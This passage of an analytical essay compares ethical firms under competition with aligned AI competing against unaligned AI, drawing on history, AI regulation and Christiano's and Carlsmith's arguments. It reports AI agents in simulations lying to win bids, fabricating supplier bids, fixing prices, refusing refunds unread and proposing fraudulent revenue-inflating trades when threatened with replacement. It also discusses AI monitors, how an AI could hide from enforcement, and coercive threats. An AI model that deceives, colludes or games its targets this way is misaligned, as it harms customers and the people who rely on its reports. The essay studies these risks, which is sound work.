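Ordinary customers have had more success in changing Anthropic's restrictions. In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude would silently limit its help with some AI research, expecting this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. It withdrew the policy after researchers protested. Willison (2026) was among the critics. After developers complained, Anthropic also made Fable 5 block fewer cybersecurity requests. Joseph Perla, whose company directs customers' requests to different AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of those blocks. Blocking fewer harmless requests doesn't lower a safety standard,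 but the complaints show that a developer can lose business over safeguards even when they affect few requests.

### Whether large profits hid the cost

Anthropic still went public in November 2026 after losing the Defense Department as a customer. Later that month, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as a $1 trillion public company.

The share price doesn't show that the refusal cost Anthropic nothing, or that it helped, because nobody knows what the company would have been worth without the dispute. The price reflects expected profits from all of Anthropic's products, and by November a court had blocked the most damaging threat, the ban on unrelated business with contractors. Anthropic couldn't have known in February that a court would do this, so it risked losing more than it eventually did.

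Anthropic's conduct fits what the two-firm example predicts for a firm with a strong product and plenty of money. It kept a restriction that lost it one large customer, but dropped a promise that might have made it lose its place among the leading developers. Principle could also explain the difference, because the company sincerely argued that pausing alone would make the world less safe and had no such argument for allowing mass surveillance. The two explanations would predict different conduct if Anthropic's profits shrank and a restriction it had kept became expensive.

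The company now also answers to people who may care less about its mission. Nolan describes it as losing allies in the safety movement that helped create it. Etsy let its B Corp certification lapse less than three years after its own share sale.

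## Whether ethical firms depend on the state, and whether aligned AI would have one

When Anthropic refused the Defense Department's terms, it lost a customer, but a federal court stopped the government from driving away its other business partners. Firms with costly standards also rely on courts and police in less visible ways. A polluting tannery may undercut a clean one, but it can't burn the clean one down or steal its hides. An aligned AI system competing with an unaligned one might have no such protection, which suggests an argument against learning anything from ethical firms:

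1. Where costly standards lasted, a state, or something that rested on a state, punished violators.
2. Enforcement needs an enforcer that can detect violations, has jurisdiction over the violator and is stronger than the violator.
3. Competition between aligned and unaligned AI has no such enforcer.
4. So the survival of ethical firms is weak evidence that aligned AI would survive.

The claim about punishment is too strong. Shoppers paid extra for Fair Trade coffee without anyone punishing ordinary roasters, and craigslist's owners gave up profit for years while their rivals remained unconstrained. But coffee roasters and craigslist still needed a state to protect their property and enforce their contracts. Nearly every firm in the historical record had that protection, so it is easy to overlook.

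Some groups have also punished violators themselves, with little help from a state.

### Traders who policed one another

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could steal them or lie about the price they had fetched. The economic historian Avner Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, argues that agents stayed honest mainly because an agent who cheated one merchant would lose the business of the whole community.

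Suppose an agent could steal 50 dinars from a merchant whose business would otherwise earn the agent 5 dinars a year for eight more years. If only that merchant stops hiring him, he loses 40 dinars in future earnings and comes out 10 ahead, but if ten such merchants stop hiring him, he loses 400.

Greif's best-known example is Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem who was accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money. By Greif's account, merchants as far away as Sicily canceled their dealings with Abūn. He complained in a letter that "no one has been repudiated as much as I have been".

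Edwards and Ogilvie (2012), in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, dispute this history. They argue that the traders used courts to enforce agreements, much as European merchants did, and that no document shows a closed coalition with a definite membership. They accept that webs of trusted associates helped some traders with enforcement. Greif replies that he never denied the use of courts, and that the studies his critics cite mention only four court disputes between merchants and agents. His critics answer that the surviving documents can't show how often traders went to court. Both sides agree that courts and reputation mattered, so the Maghribis are a poor example of enforcement without a legal system. Greif thinks courts even helped reputation work, by making cheating public and helping to define it.

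Reputation can only do this under fairly demanding conditions. Merchants have to hear about the cheating, believe the report and be able to find another agent. The agent also has to expect a long career, because one who could steal enough to retire on wouldn't care about losing future work.

The merchants also had a selfish reason to avoid a cheat, because he might cheat them next. A shoemaker who learns that a tannery poisons a river has no such reason to buy elsewhere. So reputation protects trading partners better than it protects the outsiders most ethical standards are meant to help.

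### Users who govern a shared resource

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests, pastures and irrigation systems that many people share. Each fisher gains by catching more, but if they all do, the fish run out. In 1990 Ostrom described communities that had prevented this kind of depletion themselves, some for a very long time, and listed eight features they tended to have in common. Many scholars had assumed that only a government or a private owner could prevent it.

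Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, checked her list against 91 later studies, which gave them 77 separate cases. They recorded whether each community had each feature and whether it had managed its resource successfully. Four of the features bear on enforcement:

| Feature | Successes among communities that had it | Successes among communities that lacked it |
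|---|---|---|
| Clear rules about who may use the resource | 31 of 39 | 2 of 24 |
| Monitors who are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 | 2 of 10 |
| Penalties that increase for serious or repeated violations | 13 of 20 | 4 of 16 |
| A government that leaves users free to make their own rules | 28 of 41 | 3 of 10 |

These are only associations, and the rows cover different sets of cases because few studies described every feature. Causation can also run in reverse. In one Indian study, forests with guards were in worse condition, apparently because villagers hired guards when a forest was already degraded.

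Still, the figures on monitors are striking, and a comparison of two forests in Nepal suggests an explanation for them. In one, local users hired, paid and supervised the guards. In the other, the local authorities paid the guards, users had no say over them, and people were cutting too much timber by the end of the study.

These communities governed their own members better than they handled outsiders. Village fisheries commonly depend on keeping other people's boats out, which may take more force than a village has. At Chilika Lake in India, outsiders began competing with traditional fishing communities in the 1990s. Four community members were shot in the conflict in 1999, and the national government stepped in to mediate. Irrigation communities in New Mexico have long taken their disputes with one another to outside courts, and some court agreements from more than a century ago still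 govern how they share water. An unaligned AI would be more like the outsiders at Chilika than like a community member who takes too much water.

### Whether the garment Accord needs courts

The brands in Bangladesh's garment Accord could refuse to buy from an unsafe factory without going to court. But they needed courts to hold one another to that promise, since each could save money by breaking it. The Alliance, which gave unions no right to take its members to arbitration, still reported that its factories had made most of their repairs. So fear of another scandal can probably sustain a joint boycott for several years, but without courts, a brand could quietly drop out once the public lost interest.

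The Accord also needed the Bangladeshi state to tolerate it, just as Ostrom's fishers needed their governments' tolerance. Its main threat, the loss of customers, works only because factory owners can't make brands buy their shirts by force. So private groups can do much of the punishing, but usually while a state prevents violence.

### What an enforcer has to be able to do

When enforcement was weak in the earlier cases, it was usually because the state failed to detect violators or to reach them. The United States had too few inspectors to enforce its 1938 minimum wage, and its later ban on foreign bribes didn't cover foreign rivals.

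The requirement that an enforcer be stronger than the violator is slightly overstated. The enforcer only has to be able to take away more than the violator gained, which doesn't require being stronger in every way. A fishing village can punish a member who is as strong as any of his neighbors if enough of them act together.

A fine deters a violator only if it can still be enforced by the time it is imposed. A developer, a country or an AI system that expected to gain a decisive advantage by breaking a rule would expect to be out of reach by then, like an agent who could steal enough to retire on.

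### AI companies and the law in late 2026

The claim that AI has no enforcer is mostly false for competition between companies. The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe to document them, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk, the company must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. A code of practice that companies can sign to show compliance lists loss of control over a model as a systemic risk.

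Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Like the EU's border charge on steel, the law applies to foreign companies that sell in Europe.

Restricting sales is probably the stronger threat. Suppose a developer sells $50 billion worth of AI a year, a fifth of it in the EU, and would gain $1 billion by skipping a safeguard. The largest possible fine is $1.5 billion, which deters the company only if it puts the chance of paying above two thirds. At a 30% profit margin, losing a year of EU sales would cost it $3 billion, so any chance of that above one in three would deter it.

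The Commission's main weakness is detection. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

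The EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, sent companies its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which could reveal violations that 36 people would miss. In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents they had had and what they had changed in response. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter whose signatories pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations.

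American law mostly holds companies to promises they wrote themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, if that seriously raises the risk of catastrophe. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation. But a company may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons, and Anthropic dropped its promise to pause after the law took effect.

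New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar. It gives companies 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, although there was no comparable federal law to replace them. In 1938, by contrast, the federal government set minimum labor standards that states could exceed.

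Congress has considered stricter rules. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would bar companies from deploying advanced AI unless they took part in a federal evaluation program, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. It will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Uuk notes that voters' concerns about AI helped the Democrats win both chambers in November, so the next Congress may be more willing to act.

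A poorly targeted law can make AI less safe. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) model a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist firm that adapts it for a particular use, such as in hospitals. Suppose that without a law, the developer would bring the system to a safety level of 6 and the specialist would raise it to 8. If a law requires the specialist's product to reach at least 7, the developer can stop at 4, knowing that the specialist will have to make up the difference. The product then ends up at 7 instead of 8.

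Suitable minimum safety standards for both firms can have the opposite effect and even leave both better off, because each can invest in safety without worrying that the other will do less. The European and American laws put duties on the developers themselves, which avoids the model's worst case. But the model has only one developer, so it can't show whether a law would protect a careful developer from a careless one.

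Even a well-staffed regulator would have trouble checking whether a model is aligned, since developers often can't tell how well their own safety measures work. But it could find out whether a company ran its tests and reported the results honestly, which should stop the most careless developers from gaining much advantage.

### Agreements between countries

No binding treaty limits how powerful an AI system a country may build, and no international inspectors check how powerful a country's systems are. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but not national defense. Uuk reports that the EU is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and that Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI.

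Countries can partly make up for this by controlling access to their markets. The EU can keep an American or Chinese model off the European market, but that does little about a model that a foreign army uses or that a company keeps for its own research.

Inspectors could probably verify some kinds of agreement, because training the largest models takes huge data centers that are hard to hide. They would have more trouble finding a better training method, which may exist only as a few files. Detection might not be enough either. If a government expected a secret AI project to bring it an advantage worth $10 trillion, and the harshest sanctions would cost it $2 trillion, it would go ahead even if it were certain to be caught. Other countries would have to be able to stop the project itself. Between countries, then, the claim that AI has no enforcer is close to true, though governments could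 change that.

### A majority that enforces its own rules

An unaligned AI system acting for itself would at first need computers, electricity and money that belong to somebody else. Cloud companies could cut it off and police could seize the machines it runs on, so existing states would be able to enforce the law against it as long as they could find it.

Christiano expects this advantage to last while humans hold most of the world's resources. In his view, a majority can stop a minority from doing something harmful, so a large human coalition doesn't have to copy an unaligned AI's strategy. That could make even a recurring alignment tax bearable. In the earlier example with a 10% tax every round, the AI eventually caught up, but if the humans found it every ten rounds and took back its gains, it would never hold more than about 3% of all resources.

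The majority would have to organize, though. Suppose that stopping the AI takes 10 units of resources, and that each of 99 human groups would lose 1 unit if nobody stopped it. If the groups split the 10 units equally, each would contribute about 0.1 units to avoid losing 1, but no group would spend all 10 alone. Somebody has to collect the contributions, and an organization that can make everyone contribute is already something like a state.

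Some violators could also make enforcement too dangerous to try. Christiano lists several ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. In one, an AI threatens to release a plague that would hurt humans but not the AI. In another, a minority threatens to destroy the world unless it gets an equal share. An AI that stayed hidden until it could win outright would give the majority no chance to respond.

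Aligned AI could help detect violations, since it can read far more records than human inspectors can, but rare violators are still hard to find. Suppose 100 of a million AI agents are unaligned, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 10,000 agents, only 90 of them unaligned. A more careful second check of only those 10,000, as in Anthropic's classifiers, could find most of the 90 with much less work than checking all million agents that carefully.

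AI monitors have to be aligned themselves, just as forest guards have to be accountable to the people who use the forest. If developers can align only their weaker systems, the monitors may be less capable than the systems they watch. So monitors can spread the benefits of successful alignment research, but they can't replace it.

### The danger of an enforcer that is too strong

Carlsmith agrees that the classic answer to ruthless competitors is to stop them from arising or growing too powerful. Over the long term, that could mean banning the creation of AI systems with certain values, or limiting reproduction, technological progress, military power and settlement in space. He finds this frightening because people who call for more control tend to picture the best version of it, but they might get a totalitarian one, or a stagnant world where incumbents keep out newcomers, as guilds and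 monopolies do. He also doubts that such control is possible, since the enforcer would have to foresee new threats and prevent conflict within its own ranks. He still concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of such control.

How much control people would need over ruthless competitors depends partly on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. In a comment on the talk, one reader estimated about an 80% chance that defenders would have the advantage in space. On that view, leaving ruthless competitors alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. If small attackers could do enormous damage, people would need much more enforcement.

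Enforcement also depends on how many places inspectors have to watch. The Accord's inspectors visit fewer than 2,000 factories and check wiring and fire exits. Inspecting the few companies that can train the most powerful models would be similarly limited, but inspectors would have to watch everyone if anyone could build a dangerous AI on a home computer.

Aligned AI could make an abusive enforcer worse, because it would do what the enforcer wanted. Governments today need soldiers, police and officials to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. A government whose AI systems did that work and never refused would be very hard to remove.

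## Where competition between AI systems differs from competition between firms

Courts and police helped firms with costly standards, but so did other conditions. These firms only needed to stay in business, and their rivals mostly competed on price and needed years to copy whatever they did well. However, many of their customers preferred the cheaper product. AI may differ on all of these points, and some of the differences favor aligned AI.

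### Surviving and keeping a share

The constrained tannery in the two-firm example fell from 50% of its market to 42%, but it survived, and every hide it still sold was clean. For the strategy-stealing argument to hold, however, aligned AI has to keep roughly the share of influence it starts with, because any influence it loses may go to a system with different goals. Many of the surviving firms did not meet that standard. American banks, for example, lost much of the mortgage market to nonbanks.

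The test is easier for AI in another way. A tannery with high fixed costs may have to close if its market share falls to 42%, leaving it with no share at all. People who control 42% of the world's resources have no such break-even point. If the good they can do is proportional to the resources they control, falling from 50% to 42% reduces that good by 16%, a serious but partial loss.

That assumes the decline stops at 42%. Customers can choose a different tannery every week, so an owner who finds a cheaper filter can win them back. Influence is different, because whoever holds it can use it to get more. Carlsmith is particularly interested in this kind of competition. A lasting gap in growth rates would keep increasing the loss, as in the 99% argument.

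People could also lose influence to unaligned AI without any alignment tax. Christiano points out that people care about many things besides the distant future. Suppose they control 99% of the world's resources but spend only a tenth of that on gaining long-term influence, while an unaligned AI spends its entire 1% on it. People then invest 9.9 units for every 1 the AI invests, so the AI ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%. A family that lives off its tannery's profits has the same problem against a rival that reinvests every dollar. Christiano expects this to be a one-time advantage for the AI, and thinks the majority might recover some of its loss, for example by taxing savers.

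### Ways to win without customers

A polluting tannery beats its cleaner rivals by selling cheaper leather. An unaligned AI could also win on price, and then the evidence about firms would be useful. But several of the ways Christiano lists that the strategy-stealing assumption could fail don't involve customers.

People are fragile in ways that machines aren't, because people need clean air, food and freedom from disease. An AI could threaten those things, and people couldn't threaten it in the same way. But Christiano notes that machines depend on complicated infrastructure, which may be just as easy to damage. If an aligned AI does whatever its user wants, a rival can also subvert it by changing what the user wants. People could defend against this by talking to others only under tightly controlled conditions, but few would want to live like that.

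**Bargaining by threat.** A minority can gain from threats that a majority would be foolish to make. Suppose an AI with 1% of the world's resources threatens to destroy everything unless it gets half, and will do so if people refuse. It risks its 1% to gain another 49%, so the threat is worth making if the chance of people giving in is above 2%. People with 99% who made a similar threat to get the last 1% would need a chance above 99%. Christiano has no firm view on how serious this problem is, but can imagine it being a big one.

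An AI that accepts a small chance of ruining the world can use some strategies for faster growth that a more careful AI would avoid. Among firms, reckless competitors often lose business to careful ones. If a tannery stores its chemicals carelessly and burns down, its careful rival picks up its customers. A global disaster would destroy the careful party as well, so caution would bring no such reward. Christiano still considers this a fairly small problem, because causing extinction by accident seems much harder than causing it on purpose.

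Firms do lie and steal, and Carlsmith includes a rival's willingness to do so among the ways good values could lose. How much it helps the rival depends on whether anyone checks. In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), AI agents bid for contracts from an AI client that couldn't verify their claims. The agent running on GPT-5 reflected on a lost bid and rewrote its own instructions once, and its win rate rose from 6% to 48%. Nobody had told it to deceive, but the share of its statements containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. Because that share was already high, lying alone can't explain the gain. The client also had no memory of earlier contracts, so the bidders lacked the main reason the Maghribi traders' agents had for staying honest.

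Other simulations have had mixed results. Researchers at Harvard Business School had 20 commercial models run a vending machine for a simulated year and told them to maximize profit, without encouraging or forbidding misconduct. Harvard's *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble* (2026) reports that the agents invented policies to avoid giving refunds and agreed with competitors to fix prices. In a later run of a similar test, Claude Opus 5 set a record average balance of $11,182 while fabricating bids from suppliers, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). This result doesn't show how much of the money came from the fabrication.

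Honest agents can also do well. *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026) simulated a coffee industry in which AI agents ran six firms. Claude Sonnet 5.5 earned the most as a coffee roaster, about $15,900 compared with $14,400 for GPT-6 Astra, though the gap was smaller than the variation between Sonnet's own runs. No agent cheated in those runs. In a separate test, two rival roasters were given a revenue target and told they would be replaced if they missed it. Astra then proposed that the rivals sell each other the same coffee at absurd prices, so that both could record the revenue. Sonnet refused every time. Models from two other companies accepted in most runs, and a second copy of Astra accepted in all of them. Adding one sentence that either warned of an audit or forbade fraud stopped the inflated trades.

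In these tests, a dishonest scheme often needed a willing partner, which gives honest systems some power to block such schemes by refusing to take part. Refusing would not stop theft or an AI's threat to release a plague, because neither requires a partner.

Competitive pressure can also increase misconduct that isn't profitable. In Shleifer's account, competition spreads misconduct only when it is profitable. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to choose internet memes to post for points. Harmful memes could attract more attention, but the simulated platform removed 30% of them, which made them a poor choice on average. When the researchers told the models that they had to reach a target to survive, all ten chose harmful memes more often, by about 15 percentage points on average.

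In a tournament between the ten agents, the three that posted the fewest harmful memes took the top three places, and the two that posted the most came last. This result partly reflects the removal rate the researchers chose, and the losers may have been weaker models, but it is still a counterexample to the idea that ruthlessness always wins. The agents didn't seem to learn much from removals, since they chose a harmful meme 63% of the time after a removal and 35% otherwise. Some of that gap is expected, because the agents that posted the most harmful memes also had the most removed.

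### What buyers of AI want

Buyers of AI systems may pay for part of alignment because they benefit when a system reliably does what they ask, whereas a shoe buyer gains nothing when a tannery treats its waste.

Some people in the field use the term "alignment windfall" for spending that helps with alignment and also raises a company's profit within about a year. Their standard example is training on human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer. Leike estimated that this training accounted for 5% to 20% of the total cost of an early OpenAI model, and customers liked the result better. Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, offers its own product as another example. Users stake their reputations on the product's answers, so making it truthful is part of making it worth buying.

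*AI values will be shaped by a variety of forces* argues that companies that ignore what their customers want usually lose to companies that don't. So if researchers solve the technical problem of alignment, markets and regulation will probably shape AI's values more than developers' opinions do.

Beren Millidge's *Against ubiquitous alignment taxes* adds that some dangerous abilities have no buyers. Many disaster scenarios involve an AI that plans over billions of years, but no customer today would pay for that, so a developer could leave it out at almost no cost. One reader replied that longer plans are valuable all the way from minutes to years, so developers have a reason to keep extending them. That seems right, and a system that can carry out a five-year business plan may already be dangerous.

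Millidge also argued in 2023 that even a costly constraint might survive, because a few cautious technology giants would dominate the market and soon settle into a comfortable oligopoly. In the two-firm example, that would mean high markups, which could easily absorb an alignment tax. He was at least partly right about concentration, since few companies can train the most powerful models. But those companies don't seem to have settled into a comfortable oligopoly, since competition helped to end Anthropic's promise to pause.

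Buyers can reward only what they notice, and they don't always like what is good for them. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), people were more satisfied with made-up answers than with refusals to answer. Explaining the refusals helped, but people who received occasional explained refusals were still slightly less satisfied overall than people who received none. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people imagined a conflict with someone and read an AI's response to it. Those who read a flattering response rated it higher and were more likely to say they would use the AI again, but they were less willing to repair the relationship.

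That last result also concerns a third party, the other person in the conflict. AI buyers look most like shoe buyers when the people being protected are third parties. A developer that makes its model refuse harmful requests disappoints its customer to protect someone else. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how much refusals put users off by comparing what users did after a model refused a request with what they did after the same model happened to grant a nearly identical one. He had precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. He found no clear effect in the other six.

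The largest drop was for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, so today's models may do better. Ending a conversation is also a much smaller step than canceling a subscription. But Kireyev cites a study of about 50,000 votes on a site where people compare two models' answers. In that study, models won 8% of the time when they refused on ethical grounds and 36% of the time otherwise. A developer that wanted to rank higher there would have a strong reason to make its models refuse less.

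The person who pays for an AI may want it to mislead others. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had two small models write sales pitches, then retrained them on the pitches that simulated shoppers preferred. One model's rate of misrepresenting the product rose slightly, from 2.28% to 2.60%, and real people chose its new pitches over its old ones 56% of the time. When the models wrote social media posts, disinformation from one nearly tripled, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%, while disinformation from the other fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. Training for popularity made the models' conduct worse in most of the tests, but the size of the effect depended on the model and the task.

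Workers who refuse orders have sometimes protected people from harm by firms. An owner who wants to dump waste at night needs a worker who will open the valve, and an obedient AI system can remove that obstacle. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that machines were far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Explicit, task-specific prohibitions reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it.

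So customers will probably help pay what Carlsmith treats as the cost of pointing an AI at a goal, as long as the goal is theirs and they can tell whether the AI is pursuing it. They have much less reason to pay for good values, such as a refusal to lie on their behalf. The evidence from shoes, coffee and hospitals applies to those values with little change.

### How fast rivals copy

Syverson found wide productivity gaps between competitors, which gave many constrained firms room to bear ethical or regulatory costs. These gaps can last because a rival can't easily copy a good manager or a loyal workforce. Software is much easier to copy. If a careful developer's lead comes from a training method, a rival that learns the method can match it within months, and the profits that paid for the developer's caution shrink.

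Copying also makes safety cheaper. Suppose a company spends $300 million inventing a safeguard that adds 1% to its computing costs. If it publishes the method, every other developer can get the same protection by paying only the added 1%. Anthropic's researchers published how they made their classifiers far cheaper to run, so rivals can no longer cite computing costs as a reason not to use classifiers.

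This has two limits. A company that finds a safer and more profitable method has a reason to keep it secret, and a company that expects rivals to copy such a method may not fund the research to find it. A developer that doesn't care about safety can also skip even the last 1%.

Deceptive strategies may transfer to new contracts more easily than honest ones. Ying and colleagues took strategies that agents had developed for one contract and tried them on nine new ones. Agents steered toward deception did well on all of them, and two of the models won every bid. Agents steered toward honesty did less well, with one model winning only 67% of bids. But two of the models steered toward honesty made more separate false claims per session than agents with no steering, so the comparison is partly between two kinds of deceptive strategy.

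Competition can make AI agents less careful without anyone deciding that they should be, whereas Shleifer's owners at least notice that they are giving something up when they hire a child. The agents in the Harvard study paid a fee for the text they generated while thinking. Over time they stopped weighing customers' refund requests and dismissed most of them, often without reading them. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), agents that faced a similar cost shifted toward shorter and less accurate work, although nobody had told them how the payments worked or given them any feedback.

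A tannery owner needs years to build a second plant and train people to run it, but an unaligned AI can run a second copy of itself as soon as it gets access to another computer. Aligned AI can do the same, so copying doesn't favor either side by itself, but it does shorten the time people have to notice an early lead and respond to it.

### The conditions side by side

In the table, "transfers" means that what helped or hurt firms should have a similar effect on aligned AI. "Reverses" means the opposite probably holds, and "silent" means the history of firms contains nothing comparable. The middle columns treat a careless company and an AI system acting for itself separately because the answers often differ.

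| Condition for firms | Aligned AI against a careless developer | Aligned AI against an unaligned AI system | Effect of the difference on aligned AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state could punish violators | Transfers | Transfers while states can find it and cut it off | Hurts if the system can hide |
| The extra cost was small beside the markup | Transfers | Silent, unless it sells something | Unclear |
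| Rivals were slow to copy | Reverses | Reverses | Mixed: lower rents, cheaper safety |
| Buyers often didn't care about the standard | Reverses for obedience, transfers for protecting outsiders | Silent, unless it has customers | Helps, but only with obedience |
| Owners, workers or investors sometimes accepted less money | Transfers | Silent | Unclear |
| Rivals competed mainly for customers | Mostly transfers | Reverses if it can steal or threaten | Hurts |
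| Staying in business was enough | Reverses | Reverses | Hurts |
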